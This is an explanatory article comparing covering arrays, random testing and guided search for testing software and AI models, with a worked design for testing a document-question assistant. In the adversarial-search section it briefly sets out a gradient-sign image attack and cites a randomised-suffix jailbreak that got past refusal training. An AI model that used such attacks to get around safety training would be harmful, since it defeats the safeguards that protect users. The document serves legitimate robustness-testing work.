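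Both methods include the pair once on average, but the array includes it exactly once, while random tests sometimes miss it and sometimes include it more than once. Those repeats are wasted if the pair always fails, but if it usually passes, a second test adds nearly as much chance of finding the failure as the first. An ordinary array should therefore expose the occasional failures typical of learned models only slightly more often than random tests do.

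Counting failed tests hides even this small gain. If there are no constraints and the tester assigns values to the array's symbols at random, each row taken alone is a random test, with the same chance of failing as any other. The array and an equal number of random tests will therefore produce the same number of failures on average. The array can do better only in how many different combinations those failures come from.

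### More factors, and constraints

Arcuri and Briand (2012), in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, proved several theorems about this comparison. Without constraints, random testing becomes more effective as the number of factors grows, and approaches the effectiveness of combinatorial testing. The reason is that the array itself has to grow, which gives the random tests more chances. For two-valued factors, the smallest pairwise arrays show the effect:

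| Factors | Tests in the array | Chance that as many random tests contain a given pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 68% |
| 10 | 6 | 82% |
| 126 | 10 | 94% |
| 462 | 12 | 97% |

Building an array for hundreds or thousands of factors also takes a lot of computing time, so Arcuri and Briand think random testing may sometimes be the better choice for large systems.

They point out another advantage of random tests, which is that any number of them gives some minimum chance of catching a fault of any order. The four-test array 000, 011, 101, 110 can never catch a fault that needs all three factors at 1, whereas four random tests have a 41% chance. (The comparison is less favourable to random tests if nobody knows which triple is faulty. The array contains half of the eight triples, so its chance of containing a randomly chosen one is 50%.)

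Constraints on which settings can be combined can reverse the result, and Arcuri and Briand show that random testing can then do "arbitrarily worse" than combinatorial testing. For example, if a phone has ten wireless functions and a flight mode that forces all of them off, there are 1,024 valid tests with flight mode off and one with it on. Picking valid tests at random, a tester would need about 2,360 of them for a 90% chance of trying flight mode at least once, and each further wireless function would roughly double that number. A covering array always includes a test with flight mode on, because it has to cover the pairs that contain that setting.

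Experiments on ordinary software broadly agree with the theory. *An Empirical Comparison of Combinatorial Testing, Random Testing and Adaptive Random Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2020) compared the three methods on nine real programs in 1,683 scenarios, which differed in how hard the faults were to trigger and how much the tester knew about the factors and constraints. Combinatorial testing did at least as well as the other two methods in 98% of the scenarios. Many of these were ties, and the clear differences came when faults were hard to trigger. Adaptive random testing, which picks random tests that lie far apart, was comparable to combinatorial testing in 96% of the scenarios.

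Qin and colleagues also studied 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that t-way coverage is a valid predictor of how many faults a suite detects. So coverage matters for conventional programs, even if random tests often provide enough of it.

### Twenty-five queries per question

The fairest test on learned models is Wan and Wang's experiment with damaged pictures and altered questions. They ran all 400 joint tests on every question, so they could replay any selection of tests and see what it would have missed.

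The four models have between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the 1,500 questions come from three public collections. For each model, Wan and Wang kept only the questions that it answered correctly in unaltered form and under all 40 single changes. They called a question affected if at least one of its 400 joint tests failed. The comparison is about how many affected questions each method finds with 25 joint tests per question:

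- **Random:** draw the 25 tests at random.
- **Pairwise array:** run a 25-row array over the kind and strength of each change (four factors). The result is an average over 64 different arrays.
- **Strongest first:** begin with the tests in which both changes are at full strength, then work down.
- **Learned order:** begin with the combinations that caused the most failures in the other three models, on different pictures.

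| Model | Affected questions | Random | Pairwise array (range of the 64) | Strongest first | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 89 of 145 | 46% | 51% (44–60%) | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 117 of 550 | 40% | 55% (47–64%) | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 155 of 540 | 43% | 53% (41–61%) | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 170 of 658 | 44% | 57% (47–67%) | 68% | 80% |

The arrays beat random testing on average for every model, by 6 to 15 percentage points. Even the best of the 64 arrays did slightly worse than strongest-first on every model, though by only one question for BLIP-2 and one for Qwen3-VL. A tester can't know in advance which array will do best, and the worst one found fewer affected questions than expected from random testing for BLIP-2 and Qwen2.5-VL.

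The arrays' lead over random testing is probably due in part to how the experiment counted queries. Some text changes leave a short question unchanged, for instance when the typing-error program selects no word. For this or a similar reason, about 45% of the joint tests on the selected questions merely repeated a test with one change. Wan and Wang skipped these repeats and went down each method's list until they had run 25 new tests. When an array ran out of rows, its list continued with the strongest remaining combinations, so on average roughly 11 of the "array" tests were strongest-first tests. The random baseline was not supplemented this way, so the arrays' true advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table.

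These repeats also show that pairwise coverage can include combinations that were not tested. A row that combines "blur, strength 2" with "typing errors, strength 1" counts towards coverage even if the question contains no typing error.

### Why did the strongest changes win?

Stronger changes usually do more harm, but a pairwise array has to include mild changes as often as severe ones. On average, only one or two of its 25 rows have both changes at full strength. Strongest-first starts with all 25 tests that have both at full strength, one for each pairing of a kind of picture damage with a kind of text change.

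The failures also occurred at particular points of the four-factor design. For the Qwen models, an affected question failed about seven of its 400 joint tests on average, and more than a fifth of the affected questions failed only one. The 25-row array tries each pairing of picture damage and text change at only one of 16 combinations of strengths. If only one of a question's 400 tests fails, the array has a 1 in 16 chance of including it, the same as 25 different random tests.

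Higher-strength arrays would help but need more tests. A 3-way array for these factors needs at least 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 tests, and a 4-way array needs all 400 combinations. Another option is to keep the pairwise array but allow only the two highest strengths of change, which would still take 25 tests. Comparing this array with strongest-first would show how much of the arrays' deficit comes from mild changes.

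Strongest-first testing also misses failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 tests at full strength, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed some other combination. One reason is that the program chooses new letters to alter at each strength, so a strong text change doesn't just add errors to a weak one. For Qwen2.5-VL, combining a full-strength picture change with a text change one level weaker would have exposed more than half of the missed questions. Testing all the equal-strength combinations, which takes 100 tests, left 8% and 7% undetected.

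### The price of a learned order

The learned order found a larger share of the affected questions than strongest-first did, by 12.6 to 14.8 percentage points for the Qwen models, 11.1 for LLaVA and 5.2 for BLIP-2. The BLIP-2 gain could be due to chance, since only 145 questions passed the screening. The difference was far larger with ten queries per question, when the learned order had found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions and strongest-first about 30%.

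Orders learned from other models did almost as well as those learned from the same model, so the models evidently share some weaknesses. Blur combined with neighbouring-key typos was the most harmful pairing for both Qwen models.

But the earlier results take many queries to collect. Screening about 300 new questions and running 25 joint tests on those that pass takes 10,000 to 13,000 queries, and collecting the data from three other models took another 327,000 to 420,000. Wan and Wang therefore recommend the method mainly to developers who already have complete results for earlier models and want to check a new one. Someone without such data would do better to compare an array with strongest-first, which needs none.

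The experiment also covers only one way of dividing the changes into factors, and all four models are small by current standards. Selecting the questions takes 41 queries per question before any joint test begins, and it removes every question that a single change can break. The comparison therefore applies only to failures that need both changes. It doesn't show which method would find the most failures of all kinds without this selection.

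### How adversarial search works

Unlike a learned order, which is fixed before testing starts, an *adversarial search* adjusts its choice of tests as results come in. The goal is to reach some failure as quickly as possible, and the information the search uses depends on the tester's access to the model.

With full access, the tester can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel so that the model's error grows fastest. The simplest attack makes one small step:

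new image = image + ε × sign(gradient),

where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Other attacks repeat the step many times.

If the model is behind an online interface, the search can use scores such as the probability that the model assigns to its answer. It tries a change, keeps it if the score moves towards failure, and tries another. The braking experiment did much the same, with the time to collision as the score. Even crude changes can work on language models. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues that uses a randomised search to choose text to add to the end of a harmful request. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time on leading models trained to refuse such requests.

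Guided search depends on being able to tell near misses from safe passes. If each test returns only "pass" or "fail", and failures are rare and isolated, the search has nothing to guide it until it happens to hit a failure, so it does no better than random testing.

A search that finds no failures also leaves the tester with little to report, because it may have used all its tests on variations of one promising but harmless input. A completed array gives the tester a list of combinations that have each passed once, which another person can check and add to.

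### Arrays against search on language models

Direct comparisons of arrays with guided search on language models do exist, and they are recent. STELLAR, a tool from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, searches over much the same kind of factors as an array would use. For an in-car navigation assistant, these include the type of venue, the cuisine, the minimum rating, the politeness of the request and whether it contains slang, filler words or missing words. The tool works as follows:

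1. Choose 20 random combinations of values.
2. Have a language model write a request for each, such as a polite request for an Italian bar with a rating of 4.
3. Send the requests to the assistant and score the answers from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).
4. Make new combinations by swapping values between requests that scored badly, and change a few values at random.
5. Keep the 20 worst-scoring requests and repeat until time runs out.

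STELLAR was compared with random testing and T-wise, a combinatorial method that aims to cover 4-way combinations. In tests of whether six language models would give unsafe answers, STELLAR found on average 2.2 times as many failures per test as the best of the other methods. The rate per test matters because each method had a fixed amount of time, not a fixed number of tests.

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, repeated the comparison with newer models and added assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating. Each run lasted two hours and made about 900 tests. The table averages the number of failures per run over the models in each group:

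| Application | Models | Search | 4-way combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 6 | 207 | 83 | 77 |
| Navigation, open-source | 3 | 136 | 48 | 50 |
| Navigation, BMW | 3 | 196 | 122 | 125 |
| Car controls, open-source | 3 | 90 | 57 | 25 |

Search found the most failures in all four groups. In the first three, combinatorial testing was within about 7% of random testing, as the arithmetic predicts for a count of failed tests. The result was similar for a fifth application, BMW's own prototype for controlling car functions, where combinatorial testing found 138 failures and random testing found 144. Two versions of the search that also reward variety did hardly any better there, finding 149 and 147.

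The open-source car controls are the exception, because combinatorial testing found more than twice as many failures as random testing. Coverage alone can't easily explain that difference. A request could involve at most three parts of the car, and a constraint like this can give an array a very different mix of tests from a random sample, as probably happened with the simulated braking scenarios. The failures from combinatorial testing were also much more alike than those from random testing, which suggests that the mix of tests differed here too.

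Some runs may have ended before the covering array was complete, which complicates the comparison because an unfinished 4-way array no longer guarantees that every combination of values for any four factors is tested. Each run had about 900 tests. For eight factors with five values each, an example that Sorokin and colleagues use, a 4-way array needs at least 625 rows and in practice more.

The oracle may also have favoured the search. In the safety tests, the same small model, GPT-4o mini, scored answers during the search and later judged which were failures. Its judgements matched existing labels only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). A search for low scores will find unsafe answers, but also safe ones that this judge tends to mark down. Random tests and arrays aren't steered towards the judge's mistakes. People could measure this effect by checking equal samples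 of failures from each method. It is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because search also did better on the open-source car controls, where part of the oracle compares the car's final settings with those requested.

Other evidence also mostly favours search. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) compared four search algorithms with random selection for choosing changes to language model inputs, and all four did significantly better. In the braking experiment, search caused several times as many crashes as the same number of random or pairwise tests. However, CIT4DNN's covering arrays found more failures than the search tool SINVAD, with 10,000 generated images each.

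### Does search keep finding the same failure?

As in the braking experiment, many of the failures from a search may be versions of one problem. To measure this, Sorokin and colleagues sorted all failures into groups with similar requests and answers. They then drew equally many failures from each method and counted the share of groups that the sample reached. The third column is for a version of the search that rewards requests unlike those that have already failed, and regularly replaces passing tests with new ones that are as different as possible:

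| Application | Search | Search for variety | 4-way combinatorial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 50% | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 75% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 94% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Car controls, open-source | 47% | 50% | 28% | 54% |
| Car controls, BMW | 95% | 96% | 95% | 96% |

Ordinary search produced less varied failures than random testing in most cases. Combinatorial testing is designed to spread tests out, but it produced more varied failures than random testing in only one of the five applications, and by only three points. In the open-source car controls, its failures were by far the least varied. When the search was rewarded for variety, its failures covered 78% of the groups on average, the same as random testing, but in the safety tests this reward cut the number of failures from 207 to 120 per run.

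Equal samples of failures are the right way to compare how repetitive the methods are, but they understate what a search finds in total, because it finds many more failures. The earlier STELLAR study instead counted all the failures from each method. In its safety tests, random and combinatorial testing still reached more groups on four of the six models, covering 88% to 92% of them, while the search covered 79% to 86%. On GPT-5, where failures were hardest to find, the search covered 98% and the other two 96%. So on models that fail often, a few hundred random or combinatorial tests can reveal more kinds of problem than a search that finds far more failures.

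Broad groups made by software may not match what an engineer would call different faults, so Sorokin and colleagues also examined samples of failures from BMW's navigation assistant by hand. They identified nine types, such as a wrong rating, an empty answer and a reply in German to a garbled English request. STELLAR accounted for between 48% and 91% of the failures of each type, and the other methods for the rest. The search and the unguided tests as a whole each found all nine types. Two of the types were new to a BMW testing expert: misread venue names, and answers that exposed technical details such as the name of a search filter.

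## How should such a test be designed, and what does its result show?

Suppose a company wants to test an AI assistant that answers questions about documents. The tester has chosen six factors:

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Spanish | Arabic | Japanese |
| Length of the request | one sentence | one paragraph | two pages | |
| Tone | neutral | friendly | angry | |
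| Output format | plain text | table | JSON (a data format) | |
| Attachment | none, document pasted in | file | | |
| Tool access | off | on | | |

These values give 432 combinations. Language and length alone form 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, so a pairwise array needs at least 12 rows. The following 12 are enough, with the digits in the order of the table:

000000, 011101, 022210, 101201, 112011, 120100, 202110, 210201, 221001, 300011, 311110, 322200

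Row 112011, for example, is an angry paragraph in Spanish about an attached file that asks for a plain-text answer, with tools turned on. Together the rows contain all 119 pairs and 224 of the 439 triples (51%).

The tester also needs base tasks, such as finding the end date of a contract, to run in every row of the array. Kuhn and colleagues describe the same arrangement for ordinary software, where testers run one existing set of tests on every configuration in an array. Running 20 tasks in all 12 rows, five times each, takes 1,200 runs, compared with 43,200 for all 432 combinations. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) puts the cost of a complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15. At that price, the 1,200 runs would cost $6,000 to $18,000, and the 43,200 runs would cost at least $216,000.

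### Choosing factors and values

NIST's *DOs and DON'Ts of testing* (2016) recommends deriving factors and values from the system's requirements rather than from examples of typical use, which tend to leave out important values. A factor can be a property of the input as well as a setting in the software. For example, a text search may have only one input field, but the tester can vary the length of the search text, whether it contains spaces or quotation marks, and whether it occurs in the file. A prompt's language, length and tone are factors of this kind.

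A seventh factor with two values, such as memory on or off, would fit into the same 12 rows. A fifth language would raise the minimum to 15 rows, which adds 300 runs. NIST suggests four to six values for most factors and no more than 10 or 12.

For quantities such as length, NIST recommends testing values on either side of a boundary and advises against picking low, medium and high values, which the table above uses. In an ordinary program, a boundary is a point where the code switches to a different branch. A trained network may have no such point, but the software around it often does. If the assistant cuts off requests after 2,000 words, the tester should try one request just under that limit and one just over it. If there is no known limit, an extreme value is a sensible choice, because the strongest changes exposed the most failures in Wan and Wang's experiment with damaged pictures.

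### Making every row a fair test

The 20 tasks and 12 rows produce 240 inputs, and someone has to check that each makes sense and has a known right answer. The easiest tasks to check are those whose answer stays the same in every row. A contract's end date doesn't depend on the tone or language of the request, and ordinary code can check both the date and the output format. A task that needs a web search is less suitable, because in rows with tools off, the right response is for the assistant to say it can't do the task. A speaker of each language should also confirm that the translated and angry versions still ask for the same thing.

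Some rows may be impossible. If the assistant can open files only with a tool, an attachment can't work with tools off, which rules out 022210, 202110 and 311110. Deleting these rows would lose other pairs, such as English with a two-page request. In this case the tester can repair the array by hand by switching tools on in those three rows and off in 101201 and 210201. The array still has 12 rows and covers every allowed pair. The rest of this example assumes the assistant can read files without a tool, so the original rows are valid.

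### More rows, or different rows for each task?

An array of strength 3 needs at least 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 rows, which would take 3,600 runs with the same tasks and repeats. NIST warns that 30% or more of the faults in a program may need a combination of three factors to trigger them, but nobody has a comparable figure for language models.

There is a cheaper way to try more triples. Swapping the labels of a factor's values throughout the array, for example English with Arabic, produces another valid pairwise array. The tester can relabel the values at random for each task. Every task still gets all 119 pairs in 12 rows, but the 20 tasks together try about 186 of the 432 combinations instead of the same 12. Any given triple of language, length and tone has a one in three chance of appearing in each task's array, so it appears with about seven of the 20 tasks on average. (If there are constraints,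 the tester must discard any relabelling that breaks them.)

Strength 3 is worth the extra tests when every triple has to appear with every task, for instance because a failure would be serious and may depend on the document. If the tester suspects only certain factors, a mixed-strength array like the one in the pedestrian-crossing experiments requires fewer tests.

However, relabelling makes the results harder to compare. When all the tasks share the same 12 rows, the tester can compare the rows directly, because each is tested on the same tasks. With relabelled arrays, each combination appears with only one or a few tasks, so the tester needs a statistical model to separate the factors' effects from the tasks' difficulty.

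### When does a row count as failing?

A few wrong answers in 100 runs don't settle whether a row has failed. Bhardwaj proposes three verdicts, based on a confidence interval for the share of correct answers. A test passes if the whole interval is at or above a chosen threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Suppose that the threshold is 85% and the assistant gets 90% of its answers right:

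| Runs | Correct | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass |

Bhardwaj also recommends a sequential test, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. This test takes about 54 runs on average to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100.

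Testing 12 rows raises the chance of a false alarm. If each row has a 5% chance of one and the rows are independent, the chance of at least one is 46%. Bhardwaj therefore applies a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests.

These calculations treat every run as independent, but five runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A more cautious method is to calculate one success rate per task and base the interval on those 20 rates.

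### Finding the responsible combination

Suppose the assistant fails in 30% of runs in row 112011 and about 5% of runs in every other row. Any of the row's 15 pairs, or a larger combination, could be the cause.

Grömping describes the simplest way to narrow them down: list the pairs in the failing rows and remove every pair that also appears in a passing row. Here this clears seven pairs, such as Spanish with tools on, which also appears in row 101201. Eight suspects remain:

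- Spanish with a one-paragraph request, an angry tone, plain text or an attachment
- an angry tone with a one-paragraph request, plain text or tools on
- a one-paragraph request with plain text

In this array, a single failing row leaves four to eight suspects, depending on the row. In Grömping's 56-row example, one failing row left a single suspect and another left three.

A single passing row rules out a pair as a cause of failure only if the pair always has the same effect. For a language model, a row should count as passing only if its failure rate is clearly at the normal level. A pair that raises the failure rate by only two or three percentage points could go unnoticed in a row that seems to pass.

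#### Changing one factor at a time

The tester can then make six new versions of row 112011, each with one factor changed. If Spanish with an angry tone is the cause, changing the language or the tone brings the failure rate back to about 5%, while changing any of the other four factors leaves it near 30%. If three of the changes bring the rate down, the cause is probably a combination of three values. Running each version 100 times takes 600 runs in total.

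The tester should also run the original row again. It had the highest failure rate of the 12 rows, so part of that rate may have been due to chance. The provider could also have updated the model since the first round.

This method can mislead in two ways. First, the row may contain two separate causes, such as the pairs Spanish with an angry tone and a one-paragraph request with plain text. Changing one factor then removes only one cause, so none of the six changes brings the failure rate back to normal. Second, a replacement value can itself cause failures. Trying a second replacement helps with this second problem, but only for factors with more than two values.

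*Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) argues that nondeterministic systems don't support methods that choose new tests from earlier results. That seems too strict for a model the tester can rerun as often as needed. A difference between failure rates of 30% and 5% is easy to confirm with 100 runs per version.

#### Arrays that identify the cause themselves

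Other arrays are designed to identify the cause without a second round. In a *locating array*, no two pairs appear in exactly the same set of rows, so if a single pair causes all the failures, the set of failing rows identifies it. *Robustness of Recovery in Locating Array-Based Screening Experiments* (Seidel, Colbourn and Syrotiuk, 2019) gives an example with three factors and a nine-row covering array. Two of its pairs appear only in the seventh row, so the tester couldn't tell which of them had caused a failure there. With three more rows, every pair appears in a different set of rows.

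A *detecting array* meets the stricter condition that, whichever pair is faulty, every other pair appears in at least one row without it. The simple subtraction method then leaves only the faulty pair. In *Constrained Detecting Arrays*, Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) compare array sizes for a shopping app with four factors, each with two to four values. Without the app's constraints, their covering array has 13 rows, their locating array 19 and their detecting array 24.

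Both kinds of array assume a certain number of faulty pairs, usually one. If there are more, a detecting array still includes all of them among the possible causes but may add some harmless pairs, while a locating array can wrongly rule out a faulty one. If the cause is a triple, neither guarantee holds, because the triple might not appear in any row.

Designing an array for two faulty pairs is much harder. Dougherty and colleagues calculate that 20 factors with three values each form 1,710 pairs and nearly 1.5 million sets of two pairs. Comparing every set with every other takes more than a trillion checks. Their algorithm avoids many of these checks and can build such arrays for some systems.

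Constraints can make some possible causes of a failure impossible to separate. In the shopping app, customers can use gift cards only for domestic orders with same-day delivery. "Gift card with domestic address" and "gift card with same-day delivery" therefore always occur together, and Jin and colleagues point out that no valid test can distinguish between them.

#### Ranking the suspects

A tester who already suspects a particular factor can include that suspicion in the calculation. *BayesFLo* (Ji, Mak and colleagues, 2024) starts with a probability that each single value causes failures and multiplies these to get the probability for a combination, so larger combinations start out less likely. The test results then rule out every combination that appeared in a passing test and raise the probabilities of those that appeared only in failing tests.

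In the example, suppose each individual value starts at 10%, so each pair starts at 1%. Considering only pairs, each of the eight suspect pairs rises to about 13%. If the tester considers Spanish three times as suspicious as the other values, the four pairs with Spanish rise to 20% each and the other four fall to 7%. The tester would then investigate the Spanish pairs first.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the need for such a ranking with a program that warns pilots of possible collisions. A 19-row array produced two failures, and the cause was a triple. Two older methods examine all suspicious pairs before any triples, so a tester using them would first have investigated eight pairs that did not cause the failures. Giving every suspicious combination a probability lets the tester compare pairs and triples directly. This method also assumes repeatable results, so the tester would first have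 to convert a language model's failure rates into passes and failures.

#### Regression on failure rates

Regression uses the failure rates themselves to estimate how much each value and each pair of values raises or lowers the rate. For the six factors, it has to estimate 12 numbers for the baseline and the effects of single values, and another 49 for the pairs. The original design provides only 12 rates, so regression can't estimate all 61 numbers.

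The relabelled arrays provide enough different combinations for a regression, but perhaps not enough failures. At a 5% failure rate, 1,200 runs produce about 60 failures, or roughly one for each coefficient to estimate. Regression is therefore practical only if a few effects account for most of the failures.

Seidel and colleagues use this assumption to analyse locating arrays. Their method starts from the average result, adds whichever single value or pair best explains the remaining differences, recalculates, and repeats. It can screen 100 factors with three values each using a 70-row array. In simulated data without noise, the method found all nine influential factors. It found five when each effect was half the size of the one before and the noise was 10% of the range of results.

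A tester can make a locating array more resistant to noise by requiring the rows for any two possible causes to differ in several places instead of one. For ten factors with three values each, Seidel and colleagues compared a 28-row array, where one difference was enough, with a 58-row array that required three. The smaller array first missed an influential factor at 20% noise, while the larger one found all of them even at 50%. But the larger array provided twice as much data, and the researchers didn't run the smaller one twice for comparison.

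In *Scalable level-wise screening experiments using locating arrays*, Akhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed an analysis for factors with different numbers of values, like those in the document assistant. None of these studies tested this analysis or any locating array on a language model.

### What can the tester conclude if nothing fails?

Each pair of language and length appears in one row, so it has 100 runs. If the runs are independent and all 100 succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that the pair's failure rate is below about 3%. At a failure rate of p, the chance of no failures in 100 runs is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%.

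The runs aren't independent, however, because they use only 20 tasks. What the tester can conclude depends on which tasks the claim covers:

| Claim | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Average over these 20 tasks | 3% |
| Average over all tasks of this kind | 14% |

The first bound holds even if some tasks are much harder than others, as long as repeated runs of the same task are independent. The second bound allows for each task either always failing or never failing. Repeats then add no information, so the tester has only 20 observations and the calculation uses (1 − p)^20. The second bound requires the 20 tasks to be a random sample of the tasks that users bring.

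Passing all five repeats doesn't help the tester choose a figure between 3% and 14%, because results without failures can't show whether failures cluster on particular tasks. Using 100 different tasks once each would take the same 1,200 runs and lower the bound for new tasks to 3%. But it would require five times as many tasks with known answers, and it wouldn't show how much the assistant's answers vary from run to run.

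The 3% also applies to one pair at a time. To be 95% confident about all 12 pairs of language and length at once, the tester has to raise the figure to 5.3%.

The bound for a pair also depends on which settings of the other factors appear with it. In the original design, Spanish and a one-paragraph request appear together only with an angry tone, plain text, an attachment and tools on, so the bound covers just one of the 36 possible combinations of the other four factors. The assistant could fail every time someone asks for a table in a friendly paragraph of Spanish, and all 12 rows would still pass. With random relabelling, the pair appears with up to 20 different combinations, and the 14% bound then applies to an average over all 36.

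That average gives every setting equal weight, but some occur more often than others in real requests. If most requests are short, neutral and in English, the assistant's failure rate in use could be much higher or lower than the average. To estimate that rate, the company would have to weight the results by how often each kind of request occurs.

These bounds don't cover factors the tester left out. If all 20 documents are clean digital files, the results provide no evidence about scanned pages, however many runs succeed.
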